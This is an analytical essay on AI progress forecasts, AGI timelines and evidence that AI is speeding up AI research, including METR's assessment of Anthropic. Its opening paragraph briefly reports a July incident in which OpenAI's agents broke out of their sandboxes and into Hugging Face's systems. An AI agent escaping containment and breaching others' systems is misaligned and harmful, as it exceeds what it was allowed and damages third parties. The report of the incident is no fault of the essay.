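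LeCun is also unworried about the dangers. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about incidents such as the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, and called the incidents "totally preventable". Yet in April he said acting without being able to predict the consequences might be dangerous. The two statements are compatible if he thinks good engineering can contain such agents.

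### Powerful AI that spreads slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect slow change from AI even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and predicts profound effects that take decades to unfold. Because their case does not depend on any weakness in language models, neither a weak model nor a breakthrough would settle whether they are right. In September 2025 they complained in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that disappointment with GPT-5 had won them new supporters for the wrong reason.

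*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's set of slides based on the essay, divides the spread of a technology into four stages: new methods, products built on them, early adoption, and adaptation by the rest of society. A language model is a method, and a code editor that uses one is a product. People then have to learn to use the product, and organisations may have to change their structure or persuade legislators to change the law. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and a better model removes few of them. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone involved knows the drawbacks of the delay.

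They also cite Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of AI's progress up to 2026. They call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say he was mostly wrong about the direction of its effects on society, as he has conceded. His record shows that someone can be right about AI's capabilities and wrong about their consequences, though one forecaster's record can't show that social change is always slow.

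This view removes most of the reason to race, even if AGI arrives soon. If a country needs 20 years to rebuild its industries, armed forces and public services around AI, a six-month lead in models is one fortieth of that time, and a rival that adopts AI faster can easily make it up. Governments would do better to work on adoption and on what Narayanan and Kapoor call resilience, the ability to absorb shocks that nobody predicted. They also doubt that anyone would recognise the moment AGI arrived.

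An obvious objection to this view is that AI could recursively improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI can't remove limits outside itself by improving its own design, and that researchers are nowhere near building AI that improves itself without them. They also doubt that superhuman ability is possible in some important fields. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Much of the remaining error in forecasting comes from chance, they argue, so more intelligence would improve forecasts only a little.

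Scott Alexander answers that evolution did not select humans for accurate forecasting, so there is little reason to think people are close to the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human ability depends on tools as well as biology, and that people will have AI tools too. This is some reassurance that people with AI can keep up with AI on its own, but it is less reassuring in a race between countries, where one side might have much better AI.

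Their case is strongest for schools, hospitals and most businesses. It is weaker for AI research and cyberattacks, the two uses that matter most to the racing argument. An AI company can give its own researchers a new model as soon as training ends, without waiting for customers to reorganise, and a state can use one for cyberattacks while its economy stays much the same. Racing could also weaken the speed limits, because many are rules and cautious habits that a government in a hurry may drop. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view is partly a recommendation about how people should treat AI.

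Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to it in 2026. The essays they list for this year include one from June on why AI has not replaced software engineers "and won't", and one from August on why agents "can't yet do open-ended AI research". The August title is more cautious, since "yet" leaves open the possibility that agents will learn to do the research on which an intelligence explosion depends.

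## Whether progress has beaten the forecasts

Many people in AI say that progress has been faster than almost anyone anticipated. We can test this only against written forecasts that included a number and a date. AI has beaten those forecasts more often than it has fallen short of them, and by a wide margin in mathematics and revenue. But some forecasters expected too much, and people who give dates for AGI have moved them both earlier and later since 2023.

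### Forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later compared their answers with the results. Most respondents were early in their careers and had high expectations of AI. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. If even these people underestimated progress, most others probably did too.

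The respondents predicted benchmark scores well. Their median forecast was almost exactly right for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and for RE-Bench, METR's set of open-ended machine learning tasks. It was too low for OSWorld, which tests simple jobs on a computer, and 20 points too low for Cybench, which uses tasks from professional hacking competitions. Some respondents had guessed that companies would avoid reporting high Cybench scores for fear of scrutiny.

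Forecasters expected too much on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in Python software. The median forecast was 88 percent, and the best score at the end of the year was 80.9 percent. Optimism was sensible because reasoning models suited the tasks, companies tuned their models for this benchmark, and OpenAI's o3 had already reached about 72 percent. Epoch AI has no good explanation for the shortfall and thinks it may have been chance.

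The largest error was in the revenue forecast. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (the current rate of income scaled up to a full year) of $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. Revenue started the year at about $6.4 billion and grew 4.8-fold, so this nearly twofold error amounts to a difference of about five months. At a steady growth rate, revenue would have passed $16 billion in early August.

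They also overestimated how much the public would care. They predicted that 2 percent of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did.

### The expert panel and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys the general public, AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting political events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Respondents forecast the longest 80 percent time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a value of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

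The panel's longer forecast is harder to understand. The median expert expected an 80 percent horizon of eight hours by 2030. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December would take one doubling about every seven months, which matches METR's long-run average. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes only 1.2 more doublings, so reaching eight hours in 2030 would mean one doubling roughly every three years. Either the experts expected progress to slow abruptly after 2026, or they did not check one answer against the other. The median superforecaster expected that horizon by 2028, which implies a milder slowdown.

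The panel also underestimated progress in programming. It forecast a score of 14 percent in 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test based on programming competitions, but a model has scored 33 percent. Benjamin Todd, a panel member who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the score at 53 percent by the end of 2025. The two scores may refer to different parts of the test, but both are far above the panel's forecast.

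### Eighteen months of misses

In March 2025 Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He later scored his own and other people's forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and that AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were too optimistic, but only slightly. Developments they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen.

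His own worst numerical miss was on FrontierMath. In August 2025 he forecast a best score of 32 percent for the end of 2026 and 97 percent for 2030. The best score reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He thinks he erred partly by adding where he should have multiplied. While models can solve only a few of a benchmark's problems, their score tends to grow by a steady factor. A score that starts at 2 percent and doubles every six months reaches 32 percent after two years, but someone who saw it rise from 2 to 4 and expected two more points each time would have forecast 10.

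Forecasters did even worse on mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI's model appears to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians may need years to validate the result. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpoge and Claude produced in November has passed more checks. Inc. Russia reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT had completed a series of independent technical tests by 27 November and the proof passed all the main ones. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, has not yet declared the problem solved.

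Todd had given such a result only a 7 percent chance by December 2027. Eric Schmidt predicted it in July 2025, but Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Researchers had underestimated AI before. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, in 2022 they did not expect AI to write simple Python code until about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

Todd judges company heads less harshly than the AI Forecast Ledger does in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By September 2026 the site had settled five well-known predictions and marked four as missed, three of them from company heads. Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The two verdicts differ partly because Todd considers how late a prediction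 comes true, while the site grades only whether it came true on time. The site also picks the most attention-grabbing claims, which are more likely to be wrong.

Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment in the wider economy by now.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is harder to grade because it describes a whole sequence of events. Its authors published it in April 2025, and in August 2026 they judged that reality was moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed. Todd thinks this makes it one of the most accurate forecasts. At 75 percent, something the scenario places 18 months after publication happens after 24 months. But the authors underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn, predicting $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual rate was around $65 billion. They consider their biggest error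 to be overestimating public attention to AI, as the AI Digest's respondents also did.

By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) thought reality had overtaken the scenario in one important respect. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they estimate from METR's report on Anthropic that AI is making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, a speedup that comes five months later in the scenario. Three months earlier, the chance of this was less than 4 percent under even their most aggressive model. All these grades come from forecasters assessing their own work, and the overall figure depends on which measures they include and how they average them.

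In his 2021 forecast, Kokotajlo also erred mostly by expecting things too late. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of his co-authors on that scenario, lists some of the forecast's mistakes. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. But AI-generated propaganda did not increase as he had expected.

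| Forecast | Forecaster | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: 40% by end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 40.7% | About right |
| RE-Bench: 1.1 by end of 2025 (human experts score 1) | AI Digest respondents | 1.13 | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified: 88% by end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 80.9% | Expected too much |
| OSWorld: 60% by end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 72.6% | Expected too little |
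| Cybench: 62% by end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 82% | Expected too little |
| Revenue of three AI companies: $16 billion by end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | $30.4 billion | Expected too little |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic: $90 billion by end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 | Expected too little |
| 80% time horizon: 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | The Institute's experts | 3.1 hours by May 2026 | Very probably too little |
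| FrontierMath: 32% by end of 2026 | Benjamin Todd | 94% by September 2026 | Expected too little |
| Famous open problem in mathematics: about 2054 | AI researchers, December 2024 | Apparently 2026 | Expected too little |
| Overall pace of events | *AI 2027* | 70–90% as fast | Expected too much |
| AI writes 90% of code by 2025 | Amodei | Missed | Expected too much |

People are more likely to write about forecasts that went badly wrong, so these are not a random sample. But the AI Digest fixed its questions before anyone knew the answers. On its benchmark and revenue questions, respondents expected too little three times, too much once, and were about right twice. AI therefore seems to have advanced somewhat faster than enthusiasts expected, and other people have been much more surprised.

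### How the dates for AGI moved

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive moved much closer in the years up to 2024. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, put AGI 50 years away in 2020 and five years away in 2024. In surveys of published AI researchers, the median date for machines that beat humans at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and surprised researchers about as much as everyone else.

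In 2025 many forecasters moved their dates later again, although AI was improving faster than before. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, shows how this could happen. He had thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring a 50 percent time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. Instead the horizon was doubling every 135 days, which was faster than in 2024, when it doubled about every 185 days, but slower than the pace he had thought possible.

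Kokotajlo has moved his forecasts later and then earlier again. When he and his co-authors published *AI 2027*, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI to automate coding completely, although their median dates were later. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gave dates three to five years later than the group's previous model. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* reports the new dates as the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence. Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Kokotajlo expected automated coding in 2028. In August he gave even odds that AI able to take over all AI research would arrive before 2029. In November he and his colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

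These milestones differ, so the dates are not strictly comparable, but one assumption explains much of the change. In December 2025 the group had become less confident that AI would significantly speed up research before it could fully automate coding. Eleven months later, METR's report suggested that AI was already doing so.

Hassabis has also moved his AGI forecast earlier. He estimated five to ten years in December 2025 and two to three years in October 2026. *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years* (Hunt, 2026) reports that he gave an estimate of three to five years in between. Using the midpoints of the first and last ranges, his date moved from mid-2033 to spring 2029. If he had kept to his December forecast, his estimate ten months later would have been roughly four to nine years.

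Several others shortened their timelines in November. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 percent amid a run of results in mathematics and physics. Eli Lifland's median for AI that can take over AI research went from about 2030 to 2027. Tom Davidson of Forethought also updated strongly towards earlier dates, as he explains in *Updates from METR report* (2026).

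Lifland and Davidson, like Kokotajlo and Christiano, were responding to METR's report. Outsiders cannot fully check the report because Anthropic blacked out much of the evidence, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes. Mowshowitz complains in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people were only catching up, since OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying much the same for months. If he is right, the November revisions reflect forecasters' slow reactions more than anything new in AI.

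### What larger groups expect

Respondents to the large surveys still expect AGI much later than these individuals do. The Institute's median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. The definition they used is demanding. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A single occupation that resisted automation would delay AGI under this definition.

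The panel's answers imply a date even later than 2050. The question was when most panel members would agree that AGI exists, and the 2050 date assumes that they will agree before 2100, which the median expert thinks is 80 percent likely. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40 percent. With it, the experts put the chance at 75 percent by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate questions.

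AI Impacts, which surveys published AI researchers, now has a median forecast of 2042. Metaculus forecasters had a median of 2033 in February 2026, two years later than their median a year before. 80,000 Hours thinks the Metaculus definition of AGI is both too strict and too lenient. It requires general robotic skills, but an AI could do most office work without them. It does not require long independent projects or new scientific ideas, so an AI could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs.

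The Metaculus median and the Institute's survey predate the autumn's mathematical results and METR's November report. The panel's experts may have changed their forecasts since. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026 they slightly raised their estimates of AI's likely effect on society by 2040, but most still expected an effect comparable to electricity's.

### Why AGI dates should move less than benchmark scores

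Forecasters who are right about benchmarks may still be wrong about AGI. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything before 2030 predicted higher scores, but they were no more accurate than people who expected it later. Their disagreement is partly about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades. Someone with Erdil's view can accept a forecast of very fast benchmark progress without changing their date for AGI.

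There are good reasons to doubt that the scores carry over to other work. Most benchmarks, like METR's, use tasks that a program can mark, and companies can train on tasks of the same kind. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that companies are teaching models skills one at a time, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. People learn new software on the job without training for each program. If models were about to learn that way, he says, companies would have little reason to pay for this training. He quotes Beren Millidge, who compares spending billions on expert-written examples to building the expert systems of earlier decades, in which programmers wrote experts' rules into software.

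Patel admits that part of the training may be cheaper to do once than to repeat for every customer. But the difference between benchmarks and real work is large. Naam calculates that at 80 percent success, AI handles research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. METR had warned that a specialist might do one of its tasks up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled people it timed. Even if we allow for the full factor of ten, benchmarks still overstate the length of task AI can handle three- or fourfold.

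Revenue is better evidence of usefulness than a benchmark score, because customers can stop paying for something that doesn't help them. Revenue has also beaten forecasts by more than most benchmarks have, which suggests that AI is improving at more than tests. But revenue of $100 billion a year is less than a thousandth of world output, and AI could earn far more than that just by helping people with parts of their jobs.

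Vague definitions make some AGI forecasts impossible to score. The investor Nathan Benaich grades the predictions in his annual *State of AI Report*, and by his count two of last year's ten came true, five were partly right and three were wrong. The last prediction in his October 2026 report is simply "AGI 2027". Lee points out that Benaich doesn't define AGI, so a year from now he could judge the prediction right or wrong based on the same systems. People may also stop agreeing on what the term means as models become more general. Henry Papadatos, who runs the French organisation SaferAI, says the term made sense when AI could only play chess or Go but means less now.

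No group of forecasters has both a long record of correct AI forecasts and no reason to be biased. The AI Digest recruited its respondents mainly through X and its own newsletter, and Metaculus seems to attract people who are unusually interested in AI. Superforecasters are less selected for interest in AI, but they know less about the technology, and 80,000 Hours notes that some of their predictions about computing power have already proved wrong. Company heads see new models first, but they also raise money on the promise of those models.

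When progress beats a forecast, how much earlier we should expect AGI depends on what else AGI needs. Suppose that in early 2025 someone expected AI to take five years to master checkable tasks and another five to learn on the job as people do, which puts AGI in 2035. If the first stage takes half as long, AGI arrives in 2032. If researchers work on both problems at once and learning on the job still takes ten years, the date does not change. The date moves most if AI that has mastered checkable tasks can then solve the remaining problem itself, which is roughly what the AI Futures Project expects. Patel thinks it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century.

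## Whether AI is now speeding up AI research

If AI does part of the research that improves AI, each advance makes the next one easier. This feedback loop could bring AGI years sooner and turn a lead of a few months into a large difference in capability. Anthropic's researchers already let AI write most of their code, and the company's models have recently improved faster than they used to. It is harder to tell how much AI contributed to the speedup, and whether progress will keep accelerating.

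### When the loop sustains itself

The usual model of such a loop comes from the economics of growth. Let A be the quality of AI software, meaning how much a developer's AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and let R be research effort. Then

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort makes progress twice as fast. It is probably lower, because researchers duplicate each other's work, and at 0.5 a company needs four times the effort to double its pace. The exponent β sets how quickly the remaining problems get harder. If β is 0.5 and effort stays the same, software that is four times as good improves at half the rate.

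While people do all the research, R can grow only as fast as companies hire. If AI takes over the research and supplies effort in proportion to A, replacing R with A makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth then speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows if λ is smaller. The formula behind Aschenbrenner's estimate is the special case in which λ is 1 and his r equals 1/β.

If λ − β = 0.2 and the first doubling of A takes four months, the growth rate is then 2^0.2, or 1.15, times as high, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. Each later doubling shortens by the same factor, so infinitely many doublings would fit into about 31 months. Real software cannot become infinitely good, so some limit that the formula leaves out must slow progress before then. If λ − β = −0.2, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before.

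| Doubling of A | Time if λ − β = 0.2 | Time if λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.0 months | 4.0 months |
| 2nd | 3.5 months | 4.6 months |
| 5th | 2.3 months | 7.0 months |
| 10th | 1.1 months | 13.9 months |
| All ten | 23 months | 81 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as good, and a modest difference between two exponents that nobody has measured well changes the date this happens by almost five years. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, writing for METR in July 2026, discuss a new paper that models whether the feedback could sustain itself.

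AI can also speed up research a great deal when λ is smaller than β. Suppose λ is 0.5, β is 0.7, and a company's AI suddenly multiplies its research effort by four. The software immediately starts doubling in quality every two months instead of every four. Progress then slows as the problems get harder, but it takes about 13 months to return to its original pace, and by then five more doublings have made the software 32 times as good.

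### Scarce chips and slow experiments

The simple model treats AI labour as the only thing research needs. But researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes chips and time. Suppose research effort combines AI labour L and computing power for experiments K, so that

R = L^α × K^(1−α).

If labour grows with A while computing power stays fixed, growth speeds up only if α × λ is greater than β. Suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5. If only labour counts, α is 1 and the loop sustains itself. If labour and computing power count equally, α is 0.5, α × λ is 0.35, and the loop dies out. Companies keep buying chips, which would keep progress going, but the output of chip factories would then largely determine its pace. Better algorithms would partly make up for a shortage of chips, as Aschenbrenner argues.

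Waiting for experiments similarly limits the loop. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay written before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, estimates that AI had made research engineering about 1.6 times as fast at OpenAI and Anthropic. It puts the gain in overall progress at only 1.15 to 1.2 times, because experiments need computing power. The result would be roughly the same if engineering took 40 percent of a project's time and waiting for experiments took the rest. Even instantaneous engineering would then make the project only 1.67 times as fast. To do better, AI would have to choose experiments well enough that researchers need fewer of them.

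### What METR measured inside Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on training, computing power, headcount and unreleased models, but did not try the unreleased models.

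METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade, about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and its team was not unanimous.

The calculation that outsiders can follow uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score.

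The choice of method adds more uncertainty. When a model's score on a test rises from 90 to 95 percent, the size of the improvement depends on how hard the remaining questions are, so METR had to assume how difficulty was spread across the questions. Other reasonable assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. A result of 1.1 would mean that Anthropic had hardly accelerated.

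METR got 1.4 when it included models from every developer. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two interpretations. Anthropic's early scores may understate how good its models were, which would make the later rise look too steep and mean that Anthropic has accelerated less than the main estimate suggests. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's models look worse by comparison than they are.

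The result depends heavily on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training runs ended between July and October. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it added newer models. With only the public models, one could still argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the newer models rule this out. The newer models make a lasting change more likely, but a few months of data are not enough to tell how long it will last.

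### What the public cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could state its conclusions and say where they depended on redacted evidence, but it acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

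Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This concern is reasonable if the evidence describes methods, but less so if it only describes how fast the company is moving. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

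METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. METR also disclosed that it could lose future access if it criticised a company's redactions. Midway through the work, Anthropic withdrew a planned check on how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. METR could look only at what Anthropic agreed to show it, though none of this suggests that the central estimate is wrong.

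In August, Anthropic played down how much AI was speeding up research, even though it had a reason to exaggerate before selling shares to the public. According to Benzinga (2026), the company wrote in its risk report that AI had made research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, and that it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests had become too easy. Brinsa reports that in a private version the company gave a central estimate of a speed-up of just under 2 times and said it might plausibly have passed that figure. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version.

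METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the November report that Anthropic had passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

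### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the causes add up, AI alone makes progress about 1.8 times as fast as it would otherwise be, close to the AI Futures Project's 1.7. The same share gives about 1.2 at the low end of METR's range and 2.6 at the high end. METR says it is confident that the most obvious alternative, faster growth in the computing power used for training, did not cause the acceleration. The 80 percent is still a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagree about the share.

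Researchers interviewed by METR gave different explanations for the speed-up. One said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. METR believes that factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes an explanation, apparently from Anthropic, that people made the main advances behind Claude Mythos Preview without significant help from AI. The company said it had confirmed this by interviewing them but could not substantiate it publicly because the research was sensitive. If the account is right, a large jump in capability came mostly from human ideas, even though it could look like the start of a feedback loop on a graph.

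Faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration, according to an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. The analysis leaves open how much AI contributed. It does not directly contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute as the cause, not higher spending on staff or data. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, which is usually easier than advancing the frontier.

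Staff surveys suggest a much larger effect than METR's estimate, but they are poor evidence, and METR gave them very little weight. In informal Slack polls, employees said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Even if engineering were 12 times as fast, the whole project in the earlier example would be only about 1.6 times as fast.

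Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter test of such claims. If AI made employees four times as productive, Anthropic should be willing to give it up in exchange for each employee doing four hours of work in every hour, including thinking and meetings. According to the essay, AI was very unlikely to be worth that much. Estimates of the gain may also include work that people would never have done without AI. For example, someone might use AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard that they don't need very much. For this reason, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, as well as how much time it saved.

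In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and previous METR research had shown that people find it hard to estimate such gains. METR also objected that the company had given too little weight to the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

### From more code to more research

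Code is easier to count than research, and Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) tried several standard economic models and concluded that coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. In a simple version of the calculation, research output is the geometric mean of coding and all other work. If coding output rises eightfold and the rest stays the same, research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

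Kwa assumes that each line of code is as concise and useful as before, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion. A reader replying to Kwa observed that AI lets a team test more product ideas while finding good ones about as often as before. Another reply covers the case where research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. If researchers originally spent half their time on other work, even effortless coding could only double the output of both. An eightfold rise in code therefore means either that coding can increase far more than other work or that much of the extra code has little value.

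Anthropic reported other gains in June. Tom's Hardware notes that Claude succeeded on 76 percent of the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In another test, each new model has to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic measured these results itself, nobody audited them, and the company had filed to sell shares days before reporting them.

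The tests provide less evidence about AI's ability to choose what to work on. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is still much worse at choosing goals. If people still have to decide which experiments are worth running, research effort will not grow in proportion to the number of copies of Claude, as the feedback model assumes it will.

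Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its AI research and development Claude takes on. In September it reported that Claude, supervised by people, "led" 26 percent of this work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd, extrapolating the company's data, expects Claude to lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and perhaps to automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. But Anthropic used its own models to classify the work, and Claude may have taken on the easiest work first, in which case a six-month trend is weak evidence of how quickly it will take on the rest.

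Results on another Anthropic measure have been uneven. On a test of whether a model could substitute for the company's researchers, Claude Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent, the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3, and the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8 (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*). The rise from Mythos Preview to Model 2 is progress, but the lower score for Mythos 5 shows how much a trend can depend on which models one compares.

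OpenAI's numbers give weaker support for a doubling. Since August 2025, scores on its own version of the capabilities index have risen only about 1.2 times as fast as Epoch's trend for all developers, although the two indices differ and the periods overlap. OpenAI still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### Naam's case against the benchmark curves

Naam thinks benchmark curves are misleading about automated research and prefers data on the work AI companies actually give their models. OpenAI began publishing its success rates by task length in September, Google DeepMind followed with a similar chart for a single period, and OpenAI released a longer series in November. His figures for the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time, 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, come from these data. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for vague or impossible requests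 and for faults in the models' tools.

The curves he criticises also involve estimating time horizons from index scores. Among the models METR tested, the 80 percent time horizon doubled with about every five points on Epoch's index. Todd used Anthropic's index to estimate that the most powerful models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Extending this rule to models METR has not tested makes small errors in it grow quickly. Overestimating a model's score by ten points makes its predicted horizon four times too long.

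Naam concedes that exponential growth could close even a very large gap. Closing a hundredfold gap would take about seven doublings, or 28 months at four months each. His stronger claim is that the length of real tasks models can complete is growing much more slowly than the curves predict, at least at 80 percent success. At 50 percent success, the OpenAI data imply a doubling every four to five months, as calculated earlier. Both claims can be true if models are getting better at attempting long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable. That would help researchers who check every result much more than it would help a company trying to run research without people.

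METR's estimate and Naam's figures also measure different things. METR asked how quickly Anthropic's models improve and found that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. An assistant that reliably does 16-minute tasks could save a researcher a lot of time. But the feedback loop requires much more, because AI labour cannot grow independently of human labour while a person has to divide the work into small pieces and check each one.

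Anthropic has the strongest evidence of acceleration, but it has not published comparable data on real tasks, so outsiders cannot apply Naam's test to it. Naam calls this irresponsible for a company that says AI may soon double its own pace of progress.

According to METR, AI at Anthropic could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it might soon.

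### One jump or a continuing rise

Even if AI has doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, the loop may not sustain itself. In the model with λ − β = 0.2, the pace doubles after about 15 months and then keeps rising. In the example where AI suddenly multiplies effort by four, the pace also doubles, but then falls back over the next 13 months. A company whose pace has doubled by October 2026 could be in either position.

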